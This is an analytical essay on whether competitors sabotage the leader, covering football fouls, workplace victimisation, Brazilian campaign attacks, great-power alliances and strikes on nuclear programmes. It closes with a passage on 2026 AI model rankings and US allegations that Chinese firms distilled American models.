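Referees can also be biased. Crowds may influence them in favour of the home side, and home sides are more often the favourites, as they were in three quarters of the hockey games, so a small home bias would look like sabotage by underdogs. Before adding their full set of controls, Grund and Hirsch found that players committed 2.2 per cent more fouls away from home, which could reflect bias, more defending or a change in the players' behaviour. Their later estimates allow for playing away and for each referee's general strictness, but a referee who is lenient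 only towards famous clubs would still distort the results. They also repeated the pollution analysis using only matches in which a sports magazine had rated the referee satisfactory or better, and the effect remained. That makes it less likely that impaired referees produced the result, but it doesn't test for favouritism.

The fouls that best fit the definition of sabotage are tactical ones, such as pulling back an opponent who is about to break away. The player accepts a free kick, and often a yellow card, to prevent a likely goal. A favourite that sends most of its players forward is open to counter-attacks, so it may have more use for tactical fouls than a team that stays back. A foul count that combines these with late tackles could therefore understate how much favourites sabotage. Yellow cards are a closer measure of deliberate fouls, but referees also give them for dissent and time-wasting.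 Red cards are too rare to help much, with only about one for every ten games in the matches Bartling and colleagues studied.

Some evidence suggests that players choose when to be punished. Deutscher, Sahm and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Investment Decisions in Multi-Stage Contests with Heterogeneous Players*, found that players one yellow card away from a ban were more likely to get that card when the next match was more lopsided, and so less likely to depend on them. Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern. But a player who wants a card can get one by kicking the ball away, so the finding doesn't show that players plan to hurt an opponent's chances.

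Weaker football teams tend to commit more fouls in total, and some of those fouls are probably deliberate. But the evidence doesn't show that weaker teams foul more readily when they have the same opportunity, and the best comparison of the same players in different matches found no sign that being a clear underdog made them foul more. There is even less evidence that trailing teams sabotage the team in front. Fouls depend on how close the score is, and favourites seem to react badly to losing. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach also found no sign that leaders in two-legged ties used sabotage to protect their advantage.

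### Which opponent gets fouled?

A football team can choose which of ten outfield opponents to foul, which is the closest team sport comes to choosing a target for sabotage. The football and hockey studies above count the fouls that players or teams commit, so they can't show whether a defence concentrated on the other side's best player.

Stars would probably suffer the most fouls even if nobody targeted them, so counting the fouls each player suffers is only a start. Stars receive the ball more often, run at defenders more often and do so in places where letting them get away is dangerous. Dividing fouls by touches corrects for only part of this, because a central defender may touch the ball 70 times with nobody near, while a winger touches it 40 times with an opponent at arm's length. It would be fairer to divide by the number of times a player had the ball with an opponent close enough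 to tackle.

Even a high rate on that measure would have two possible explanations. Defenders may foul a star because stopping the star is worth conceding a free kick, or because the star has just gone past them and they were too slow. Fouls away from the ball would better distinguish the two, since the victim has not just beaten anyone. So would cases in which a defender could have stopped either of two attackers equally close to the goal. If defenders fouled the better attacker more often, they would be choosing whom to foul by strength.

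Such a test could also check Gürtler's prediction that opponents will sabotage a team's weaker member. This prediction seems most plausible for a defence that is only as good as its worst player.

Stars can also affect the figures in the other direction. Nieken and Stegh note that hockey players sometimes commit infractions to protect their team's stars. A team with a star may then incur more penalties because opponents have been rough with that player, and a count of penalties would include the retaliation but not the rough play that provoked it.

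In basketball, some fouls give the fouled player free throws, which are unopposed shots at the basket. In a well-known tactic, teams openly and deliberately foul the opponent who is worst at free throws, even when that player doesn't have the ball. The tactic is called "Hack-a-Shaq" after Shaquille O'Neal, one of the dominant players of his time, who missed nearly half of his free throws. O'Neal was both a star and a poor free-throw shooter, so we can't tell from his case alone which mattered more. But teams have also used the tactic against much lesser players who shot free throws badly, and have had little reason to use it against stars who rarely miss.

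## Are front-runners attacked more at work and in elections?

Offices and elections usually have several rivals at once, so anyone who wants to do harm has to choose whom to harm, which is rarely the case in sport. But sabotage is harder to measure in these settings. Offices have no referee to record it, so researchers mostly rely on what employees report. Attacks in elections are public, but many are fair comment rather than sabotage.

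### High performers as victims

Workplace psychologists use "victimisation" for hostile treatment by colleagues, which ranges from insults and exclusion to sabotage. In *Victimization of High Performers*, Kim and Glomb (2014) found that high performers were more likely to be victimised in a sample of 4,874 university staff in 339 work groups. They then studied 217 employees in 67 groups at three organisations, using several sources of data at two points in time. High performers were again victimised more, and envy from fellow group members statistically accounted for the link. The link was weaker among employees who identified with their group. This doesn't prove that envy was the cause, since an arrogant high performer might attract both envy and hostility.

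Jensen, Patel and Raver (2014), in *Is It Better to Be Average?*, asked whether poor performers are attacked too. They reasoned that people consider the risk of attacking a particular colleague. Top performers tend to have the organisation's support, so bullying them openly is risky, and anyone who wants to hurt them is safer doing so covertly.

The study took place in an office of an American financial services firm, where supervisors rated each employee's effort. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Both Stars and Blunderers Get Bullied at Work*, low performers were more likely to suffer swearing, yelling and threats, while excellent performers tended to suffer sabotage, ostracism and back-stabbing. The newspaper Dawn reports that high performers averaged 3.37 for covert victimisation, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (once a week or more), and that victimisation increased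 with the gap in performance within the group. High performers' protection seems to have changed how they were attacked without leading the attackers to choose other targets.

Character also mattered. Selfish and manipulative high performers suffered most, while cooperative ones suffered less the better they performed. A simpler explanation for this is that people attack coworkers they dislike. The theory that they attack whoever is most likely to win the next promotion fits less well, unless selfish high performers are also more dangerous rivals.

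Self-reports are weakest for the kind of harm that high performers mention. People know when a colleague has shouted at them, but someone left off an email may never find out, or may suspect a plot when a colleague just forgot. High performers who expect envy might see more of it than there is. They may also deal with more colleagues in a day, which increases their exposure. Self-reports can still show that hostility within a group falls more on some members than on others, which a judo fight cannot show. They are less useful for finding out whether the attackers were close rivals or people with no hope of catching up.

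Scientific American describes a study by Elizabeth Campbell and colleagues of 350 stylists in 105 Taiwanese salons. Peers were more likely to belittle and insult high performers and damage their reputations than to treat low performers this way, and the mistreatment was worse in more collaborative teams. This seems to conflict with Kim and Glomb's finding that identifying with the group protects high performers. In *Envy Influences Interpersonal Dynamics and Team Performance*, Tai, Keem and colleagues (2022) found that teams did worse where envious members were more inclined to mistreat the people they envied, but that a strong shared identity reduced the damage. The findings may be compatible, because working side by side gives people more chances to compare themselves and to do harm, whether or not they feel loyal to the team.

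The person ahead may also attack someone who is catching up. Tariq and colleagues (2019) argue that supervisors may abuse high performers who catch the attention of senior managers and so threaten the supervisors' own standing.

People can envy or dislike their colleagues without competing for a prize, but prizes seem to make them treat one another worse. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a survey by Drago and Garvey in which Australian employees helped one another less when their pay depended on relative performance. They also describe a former Microsoft review system that ranked employees against each other, gave bonuses and promotions to the best, and left the worst fearing for their jobs. One engineer reported that colleagues would "openly sabotage other people's efforts".

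### The logic of a three-way race

Elections with a single winner are closer to the contests in the theory. *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) models races in which the candidate with the most votes wins. With two candidates, the front-runner campaigns more positively than the opponent. With three, the runner-up and the third-placed candidate attack only the leader, if they attack at all, and the leader attacks only the runner-up. A candidate who trails by a large margin sticks to positive campaigning.

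Theilmann and Wilhite tested these predictions in 1998 by asking political consultants about hypothetical races. All the consultants chose the strategies the model implies, according to *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective*. This is encouraging, though the consultants faced no consequences if their advice was wrong.

Nakaguma and Souza (2022), in *Electoral Campaign Attacks*, reached similar results with a model that makes the reasoning easy to follow. Each candidate starts with some support. An attack takes a small part of the target's support and divides it equally between the other two candidates, whichever of them attacked. Luck then raises or lowers everyone's support, and the candidate with the most wins. For small attacks, their formulas imply approximately

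gain in attacker's chance of winning = 1.5 × support the target loses × attacker's chance × target's chance

Each candidate gains most by attacking the stronger of the two opponents, who has more support to lose and a better chance of winning. The runner-up also gains more from attacking the leader than the leader gains from attacking the runner-up. The product of their chances of winning is the same whichever one attacks, but the leader has more support to lose. If the third candidate becomes stronger, the leader and the runner-up gain less from attacking each other, because more of the benefit goes to the third candidate.

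### True and false attacks

Much negative campaigning is not sabotage in the full sense. A candidate who truthfully points out that the leader broke a promise hurts the leader's chances by informing voters about the leader's record, without making that record any worse. Companies do the same. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe how the soup maker Progresso advertised that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing monosodium glutamate. Campbell's American soup sales fell by 4 to 5 per cent. A false accusation, by contrast, makes people judge the victim on something that never happened.

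Nakaguma and Souza focused on false or defamatory attacks. Brazilian law entitles a candidate who suffers slander, defamation or a false accusation to reply in the same medium at the attacker's expense. Suing for this right is cheap, and a judge must decide the case within 72 hours. Nakaguma and Souza collected these lawsuits from the 2012 and 2016 mayoral elections in all but three states, covering 10,461 races. They counted a lawsuit as evidence of an attack even if they did not know the ruling, but their results also held when they used only lawsuits the victim had won.

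The table compares the model with races that had three serious candidates, each with more than 15 per cent of the vote. The middle column applies the formulas to Nakaguma and Souza's illustrative starting supports of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, with each attack removing a tenth of the target's support.

| Attacker and target | Attacker's gain in the model (percentage points) | Share of Brazilian races with such an attack |
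|---|---|---|
| Runner-up attacks leader | 0.73 | 5.2% |
| Third-placed attacks leader | 0.66 | 3.1% |
| Leader attacks runner-up | 0.54 | 4.5% |
| Third-placed attacks runner-up | 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Leader attacks third-placed | 0.33 | 2.5% |
| Runner-up attacks third-placed | 0.30 | 1.4% |

All three candidates tended to attack the stronger of their two opponents. Counting each attacker at most once per target, 79 per cent of attacks by runners-up targeted the leader, as did 66 per cent of attacks by third-placed candidates. Random targeting would give 50 per cent. Chance is not a plausible explanation, and the preference remained after Nakaguma and Souza controlled for incumbency, campaign spending and other characteristics of both candidates. This is much clearer evidence of target choice than the Bonn experiment provided, and it comes from people competing for a job they wanted.

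Nakaguma and Souza describe the runner-up as the most aggressive candidate, and the most common attack is the runner-up's on the leader. But leaders attacked about as often in total, with a combined rate against both opponents of 7.0, compared with 6.6 for runners-up. Leaders in other elections have also attacked their rivals. Gross and Johnson (2016), in *Twitter Taunts and Tirades*, examined the tweets in which the 17 candidates for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination mentioned one another, partly to see whether candidates attack only those ahead of them in the polls. Donald Trump clearly did not, since he led the polls for most of the contest and insulted rivals far behind him. In 1972 Richard Nixon's re-election campaign ran dirty tricks against Edmund Muskie, the Democrat whom Nixon's aides considered the most dangerous potential opponent. The strongest player in Amegashie and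 Runkel's knockout model similarly targets a dangerous potential opponent.

Nakaguma and Souza ranked the Brazilian candidates by the final result, so if an attack brought down a leader, it appears in the data as an attack on the runner-up. This would understate how often leaders were attacked. However, early polls from 78 races closely matched the final vote shares, and excluding close races did not change the results.

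The other weakness, which is harder to remove, is that an attack enters the data only if the victim sues. Leaders may be more willing to sue, perhaps because they have better lawyers. The rates in the table would look much the same if attackers chose victims at random, but leaders sued about twice as often as runners-up, and runners-up almost twice as often as third-placed candidates.

### Second place by a handful of votes

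To isolate the effect of standing, Nakaguma and Souza used elections in which second and third place were nearly tied, so luck largely decided which candidate came second. Earlier research by Anagol and Fujiwara had shown that merely being the runner-up improves a candidate's prospects in the next election, apparently because voters who want an alternative to the winner settle on the runner-up. Nakaguma and Souza found that these runners-up were about 2 percentage points more likely to be attacked in the following election than the third-placed candidates, of whom 1.2 per cent were attacked.

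Some of this gap arises because runners-up are more likely to stand again, and people don't slander candidates who aren't standing. About a quarter of the third-placed candidates stood again, and the near-tied runners-up did so about 12 percentage points more often. If the extra returning candidates were attacked as often as third-placed candidates who returned, roughly 5 per cent of the time, they would account for about 0.6 of the 2 points. Under a cautious assumption, Nakaguma and Souza estimate that coming second adds 3.7 points to the risk of attack for a candidate who stands again, but the margin of error includes zero.

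The increase came entirely from places where the second and third candidates together won at least as many votes as the winner, so a united opposition might have succeeded. That fits the idea that people attack rivals who could beat them. Readiness to sue is also a less convincing explanation here, because the two groups were alike in campaign spending, education and nearly every other characteristic Nakaguma and Souza compared. However, a candidate with better prospects may have more reason to go to court. The comparison is between second and third place, so it doesn't measure the effect of being in front.

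### When the nearest rival matters more

Brazilian cities with more than 200,000 registered voters hold a second round between the top two candidates if nobody wins outright, so first-round candidates there are competing partly for second place. Nakaguma and Souza compared cities on either side of the threshold and found that attacks between the second- and third-placed candidates were about 24 percentage points more common in the larger cities, up from 5 per cent in the smaller ones. Attacks involving the leader showed no clear change. The estimate is based on few cities, and the true rise could be anywhere from about 7 to 40 points. Still, an increase is consistent with Huang and colleagues' theory that equal rewards for first and second place draw sabotage away from the strongest contestant.

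A candidate's nearest rival may also be the one who appeals to the same voters. Two conservatives facing a socialist may fight each other harder than either fights the socialist, even if the socialist leads. This cannot happen in the simplest version of Nakaguma and Souza's model, because the support a target loses always divides equally between the other two candidates. But it could happen if the third-placed candidate gained three quarters of the support the runner-up lost, and still only half of what the leader lost. With the supports used in the table, attacking the runner-up would then raise the third-placed candidate's chance of winning by 0.69 points, slightly more than the 0.66 from attacking the leader.

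Systems with many parties should produce many of these cases. The Brazilian study controls for membership of the main parties but not for how close two candidates' views were, so some attacks on leaders may have been prompted by ideological closeness rather than by the lead. Conversely, a researcher who classified rivals only by ideology could mistake an attack on the front-runner for a quarrel within one camp. Separating the two explanations requires races in which the leader and the closest ideological rival are different people.

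### Extra berries

Experimenters can hardly make a randomly chosen politician or employee look more successful to see whether rivals attack, but the biologist Joah Madden ran a similar experiment on spotted bowerbirds. Males of this Australian species build and decorate twig structures, called bowers, to attract females. Madden had shown that the number of green *Solanum* berries on a bower best predicted a male's success in courtship. When he added berries to some bowers, rival males destroyed more of those bowers. Science News' *Cheap Taste?* notes that the berries are not rare, so scarcity can't be what stops most males from displaying more. Madden's explanation is that the number of berries reflects a male's rank, and neighbours attack a male who displays more than his rank allows.

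The experiment changed how successful a male looked without changing how strong he was. Neighbours may have attacked because the extra berries made him a greater threat to their own chances of mating, or because he was bluffing. Adding berries to the bowers of high-ranking and low-ranking males separately would help distinguish these explanations, since only the low-ranking males would be bluffing. In satin bowerbirds, a related species, the best bowers suffer the least destruction. Strong males may defend their bowers better, but destruction also lowers a bower's quality, so causation could run in either direction.

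Sabotage also depends on whether rivals can reach a male's display, however impressive it is. *Bower Destruction, Decoration Stealing and Female Choice in the Spotted Bowerbird* recorded little destruction or theft at another site, apparently because the bowers there were too far apart.

### Leader, nearest rival or weakest

Leaders were the main target in Brazil's three-way races. On the same count as before, they received 45 per cent of the attacks, compared with 33 per cent for runners-up and 21 per cent for third-placed candidates. Leaders would have received a third of the attacks if targeting had been random, and two thirds if everyone had attacked only their strongest opponent. Third-placed candidates attacked the leader about twice as often as the runner-up, whereas the lowest performers in Charness and colleagues' status experiment targeted the person just above them. One possible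 explanation is that rank itself was the reward in the laboratory, while finishing second in a mayoral race is worth little. When second place is valuable, as in the first round in large Brazilian cities, the nearest rivals attack each other more.

The workplace studies show no such ordering. In the Taiwanese salons, high performers were mistreated more than low performers. In the American financial firm, both groups were mistreated, high performers covertly and low performers openly. Only the covert mistreatment looks much like sabotage, since shouting at the weakest member of a team rarely improves anyone's chance of promotion. Among the spotted bowerbirds, the victims were males whose displays were too impressive for their rank, and these were not necessarily the leading males.

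## Do states combine against, or strike, the one that is ahead?

States have far more to lose than athletes or mayoral candidates, and no referee or court can reliably punish one state for attacking another. Two bodies of evidence bear on whether states go after the leader, one on the alliances that great powers have formed against each other over five centuries and the other on attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941. In both, states had several rivals and could choose which to oppose.

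### Alliances against the strongest army

In political science, states "balance" when they arm or join forces to resist a stronger state, and "bandwagon" when they side with it. Many scholars take balance-of-power theory to mean that great powers almost always combine against the strongest of them. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that this is true in continental Europe but not on the world's oceans.

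Balancing differs somewhat from sabotage, because a state that arms itself improves its own position, and an alliance may never harm the leader. But alliances show which rivals a state will make sacrifices to resist, and they are easier to observe than most sabotage.

Levy and Thompson's earlier work on Europe since 1495, summarised in their *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), found that great powers systematically balanced against leading land powers that came close to hegemony, meaning dominance over all the others, but not against weaker leading land powers. Being first was evidently not enough to unite the rest.

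In Gürtler and Münster's model, by contrast, a lead of a single step is enough to draw attacks. The difference may arise because their game ends after two rounds and the leader takes the whole prize, whereas European politics had no final round and a state won nothing for being slightly stronger than its neighbours. Only a state close to hegemony threatened to end the contest.

There are few independent cases, however many years the data cover. Balance-of-power theorists usually cite five bids for dominance by three countries: Spain under Philip II, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and Hitler. These leaders also invaded their neighbours, so it is hard to tell whether other states combined against their strength or their conduct. Armies also grow during wars, so a fair test must measure strength before the coalition formed.

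*The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011) uses the Napoleonic Wars to show that counting the states on each side can also mislead. Many states sided with France because they feared reprisals or hoped for territory. Austria fought almost alone in 1809, and so did Russia when Napoleon invaded. A head count would suggest that Europe sided with the stronger power, but the few states that resisted were strong enough to endanger France. Fiammenghi would instead look at the leader's chance of survival, which can fall even as the leader grows stronger, as Germany's did between 1887 and 1908.

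### Why the leading sea power attracted allies

Levy and Thompson found the reverse of the European pattern at sea. Coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when it held a larger share of naval strength. Great powers also allied with it more often than against it, and in larger groups. The leading sea power was the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and later the United States.

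Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. States care most about their territory and their political system, and a large army can invade, seize land and depose a government much more easily than a navy can. Sea powers mainly want markets. Other states may resent unfair terms of trade, but they fear invasion far more. An alliance with the sea power can also bring them trade, a share of the spoils of war, or help against a threatening neighbour. Other sea powers are the exception, because they have more to fear from the leading sea power than land powers do.

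Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues instead that continental states are too busy guarding against each other to challenge an island power. A navy able to threaten an island power is expensive, and a state that pays for one has less to spend on defending its land borders. Continental powers could overcome this by joining forces, so the island power tries to keep them apart by promising support and threatening enmity.

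Frendem applies similar reasoning to land powers. A state that resists a potential hegemon uses up resources it may need against its neighbours, who may ally with the potential hegemon. A state that sides with the potential hegemon is safer from its neighbours but makes hegemony more likely. Frendem expects each state to choose the smaller risk, and reports that European politics from 1683 to 1913 supports this. Like the candidates for second place in large Brazilian cities, a state may have more to fear from a nearby rival than from the leader. States can even combine against the weakest, as when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up all of Poland between 1772 and 1795.

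### When the lead is too large to overturn

No coalition of great powers formed against the United States after the Cold War, although its lead was the largest in modern history. Fiammenghi's theory could account for this without any appeal to sea power. It divides a state's rise into three stages:

- While the state is weak, more power makes it safer, because it deters enemies and becomes a more useful ally.
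- Past a first threshold, its allies need its protection less and resent its control more. Some leave, neutral states join the other side, and more power makes it less safe.
- Past a second threshold, no coalition could defeat it, so its rivals give up and side with it.

The second and third stages resemble Gürtler and Münster's prediction that rivals attack a leader they can still catch and stop once the lead is safe. Fiammenghi gives Macedonia and Rome as examples of powers that grew too strong for any possible opposition to stop.

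The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe its thresholds. A defender can fit it to any outcome by placing the leader in the second stage if a coalition formed and in the first or third if none did. Fiammenghi makes much the same complaint about the wider realist school of international relations, in which one version or another can explain any outcome. A real test would have to set the thresholds before looking at what rivals did.

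The explanations do differ on what will happen if the American lead shrinks until a coalition could overturn it. Fiammenghi's theory predicts that other states will begin to balance against the United States, while Levy and Thompson's predicts little change as long as the United States does not threaten other great powers' territory. Levy and Thompson also warn in their 2007 paper that the patterns of the last five centuries probably do not generalise to other systems.

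### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are much closer to sabotage, because they are usually meant to stop a rival from acquiring something. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, along with many attacks that governments or officials considered but abandoned.

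The table groups Fuhrmann's cases, plus the recent attacks on Iran, by which side was ahead in nuclear technology at the time. Each pair of attacker and target counts once, however many attacks there were, and states in a joint campaign count as one attacker. Most experts believe Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, and the table is based on that view.

| Attacker's nuclear position | Attacks carried out | Attacks considered only |
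|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the target | Israel on Iraq; United States on Iraq; Israel on Syria; United States and Israel on Iran | United States on the Soviet Union, China and North Korea; Soviet Union on South Africa and China; India on Pakistan |
| About level | Iran on Iraq; Iraq on Iran | None |
| Behind the target | Iraq on Israel | Egypt and Libya on Israel; Pakistan on India; South Korea on North Korea |
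| Afraid of being behind | Allies on Germany | None |

The attacker was ahead in ten of the 18 pairs and behind in five. Iraq was the only trailing state that carried out an attack. It fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991 and missed by a wide margin. The Allied attacks on German heavy water, a material for reactors, come closest to a successful attack on a leader, because the Allies wrongly feared that Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb.

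In most of these cases, a state that was ahead attacked, or considered attacking, one that was catching up. This is the opposite of the usual claim that leaders attract sabotage. A leading state attacks to keep its lead, whereas a trailing state attacks to overturn it. In AI too, the front-runner could be the attacker.

Leading states also considered attacking weaker rivals instead of their strongest one. In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme, although the Soviet Union was a far greater danger to the United States. The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, five years after the first Chinese nuclear test. The obvious reason is that China could do much less in return, which made it what Münster would call an easy victim. The choice also resembles the early round of Gürtler and Münster's model, in which two front-runners attack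 the third player to put it out of contention. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack South Africa's nuclear programme, but the United States did not take up the idea.

However, leaders often leave challengers alone. Fiammenghi cites the argument that Britain could have gained by intervening in the American Civil War and weakening a rising power, but chose not to. He argues that more power would hardly have made Britain safer, so intervening would have been a needless risk.

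### Enemies are attacked more than front-runners

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) draws on a dataset of every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, another's nuclear facilities. The best predictors of these cases were a history of violent conflict between the two states and an authoritarian government in the target state.

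The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate this large would rarely arise by chance, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result. This rules out a calculation error but does not make up for cases missing from the data.

Fuhrmann gives the example of Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was hostile to Israel. Israel did not attack its facilities, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in 1981. Syria is a closer comparison because two states considered attacking the same target. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor. Bush thought the raid would be easy but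 refused because of the likely political reaction. Israel, which had fought several wars with Syria, then bombed the reactor. Both states were far ahead of Syria, so rank cannot explain why only one attacked.

Some of the link with violent conflict may come from opportunity, since a state already at war has aircraft in the air and already faces much of the political fallout of attacking. Five of the eight pairs in the table's middle column began during wars that were mainly about other things. Iranian aircraft first hit Osiraq on their way home from another bombing raid, and Iraq's attacks on Iran's Bushehr power plant were part of a wider campaign against economic targets.

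The evidence on authoritarian governments is harder to interpret. According to Fuhrmann, every attack on a state without nuclear weapons was on a non-democracy, although four democracies (Australia, Britain, France and India) considered building the bomb or built it. He suggests that other states trust democracies more because courts and legislatures restrain their leaders. But three of those four were allies of the United States, which had little reason to attack them. Democracy also did not stop Egypt from considering an attack on Israel in 1967, or Pakistan from considering one on India in 1984.

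Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenge the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation prevents attacks, but individual cases seem to contradict them. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected severe military consequences, and India called off an attack on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. This conflict may arise from how the researchers counted attacks. If they counted planned but abandoned attacks the same as completed ones, their analysis can show what makes governments consider attacking, but not what stops them at the last moment.

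### Did it matter how close the target was to a bomb?

A programme close to producing a weapon is a more urgent threat, but it may also be harder to destroy. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility and were not about to build a weapon. For Iran, he lists six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. Suppose, with invented odds, that an attack on any one site has an 80 per cent chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. An attacker with one target succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while an attacker who must destroy all six succeeds only

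0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26, or 26 per cent of the time

The cases before 2025 fit the idea that attackers prefer early targets. Kennedy considered attacking China when it was within a few years of its first test, and the Soviet Union considered attacking South Africa when that country seemed to be preparing a test, but neither attack took place. The main exception is Iran, which Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 even though it had spread its programme over many sites and enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons typically use. There are too few cases to tell whether being close to a weapon raises the risk of attack, lowers it or does both at different stages.

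### How much time did the attacks buy?

The clearest figure for delay comes from the Second World War, when Allied bombing in 1943 set back production by a few months at the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water. Saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. For most other attacks, researchers know what was damaged but not how long the damage delayed the target in getting a weapon.

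Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, but scholars still disagree about what this achieved, partly because Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret. The United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 but missed some because it did not know they existed. An American missile strike in 1993 significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium. In 2007, Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that had not yet started operating, and Syria bulldozed what remained.

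The attacks on Iran were far larger. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities for 12 days. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but inspectors had never seen. Further attacks followed in 2026. According to PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026), Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that October that there was no evidence Iran had repaired the damaged sites. He remained concerned about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

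The attacks also made Iran's progress harder to follow. Iran has not let IAEA inspectors return to the bombed sites since June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The damage to the known plants was severe, but nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how many months or years it delayed the programme. If Iran has moved work to places the attackers don't know about, the delay could be much shorter than the damage suggests.

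### Attacks missing from the record

Historians learn about abandoned plans mostly from archives, memoirs and interviews, which are more plentiful for the United States than for the Soviet Union or China. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the North Korean crisis of 1994, later said publicly that his government had been prepared to risk a war. Officials in more secretive states rarely say such things. Because the United States has also usually been ahead, the table may overstate how often leading states consider attacks compared with trailing ones.

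Secret operations are even easier to miss. In 2010 security researchers discovered a computer worm that had damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. They found it because it had spread to computers elsewhere. Experts widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility. A trailing state that cannot risk open war with the leader has the most reason to work in secret, so attacks on leaders may be missing from the record more often than attacks on challengers.

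Deterrence also prevents attacks that rivals want to make. Suppose rivals want to attack ten leaders and ten challengers, and fear of retaliation stops nine of the attacks on leaders but only five of those on challengers. Leaders would then suffer one attack and challengers five, even though rivals wanted to attack both groups equally. The rarity of attacks on leading nuclear powers is therefore good evidence that a leader able to retaliate is fairly safe from open attack, but poor evidence that its rivals don't want to bring it down.

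## What have rivals done to the leading AI developers so far?

The record of attacks on nuclear programmes covers eight decades, and it is usually clear which state was ahead. The AI rivalry is much younger, and in late 2026 evaluators disagree even about which company is ahead.

### Who is ahead

Three rankings published in the second half of November 2026 put three different American companies first. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a weighted average of nine tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI's model first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. Google held the top three places on Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary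 by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic's best model came seventh, 24 points behind Google's. Under the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer Google's answer about 53 per cent of the time.

It is harder to say how often the leader has changed. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic first in July. Anthropic led again in late October, by one point over OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and in mid-November, each time with a different model. Another company may have led in between, because by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored one point more than the Anthropic model that had led in October.

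The order of countries is clearer, since American companies came first on all three lists, but the size of their lead over China is unclear. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. On Arena, the best Chinese model was 22nd, with a rating 2.6 per cent below the leader's. That percentage means little, because the zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.5 per cent without changing the ranking. In Artificial Analysis' October index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46 and the leader 58, a gap of 21 per cent, although Kimi had the highest score on one of the index's nine tests.

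Rivals can target a leader only if they can identify it, which was one of Gürtler and Münster's conditions. Governments can see that the United States is ahead of China, but a company that wanted to harm the leading developer in November 2026 would have had to decide which of three companies that was.

### Copying the strongest models

Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, is a legal and common way to give small, cheap models some of a large model's skills. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in breach of the owners' terms of use (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies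 allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The companies could choose among several American developers, so the allegations give a rough idea of which ones they preferred. By the agencies' account, all six copied Anthropic's models, five copied OpenAI's, at least three copied Google's and at least two copied those of Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in Artificial Analysis' October index, although much of the copying took place earlier, when the order may have been different. A preference for the strongest developers wouldn't show that the companies wanted to weaken them, because a stronger model is more useful to copy. The companies also allegedly copied older and cheaper models, and one that OpenAI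 lets anyone download.

The agencies say that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have got only the dates wrong, but the discrepancy is still a reason not to rely heavily on any single entry.

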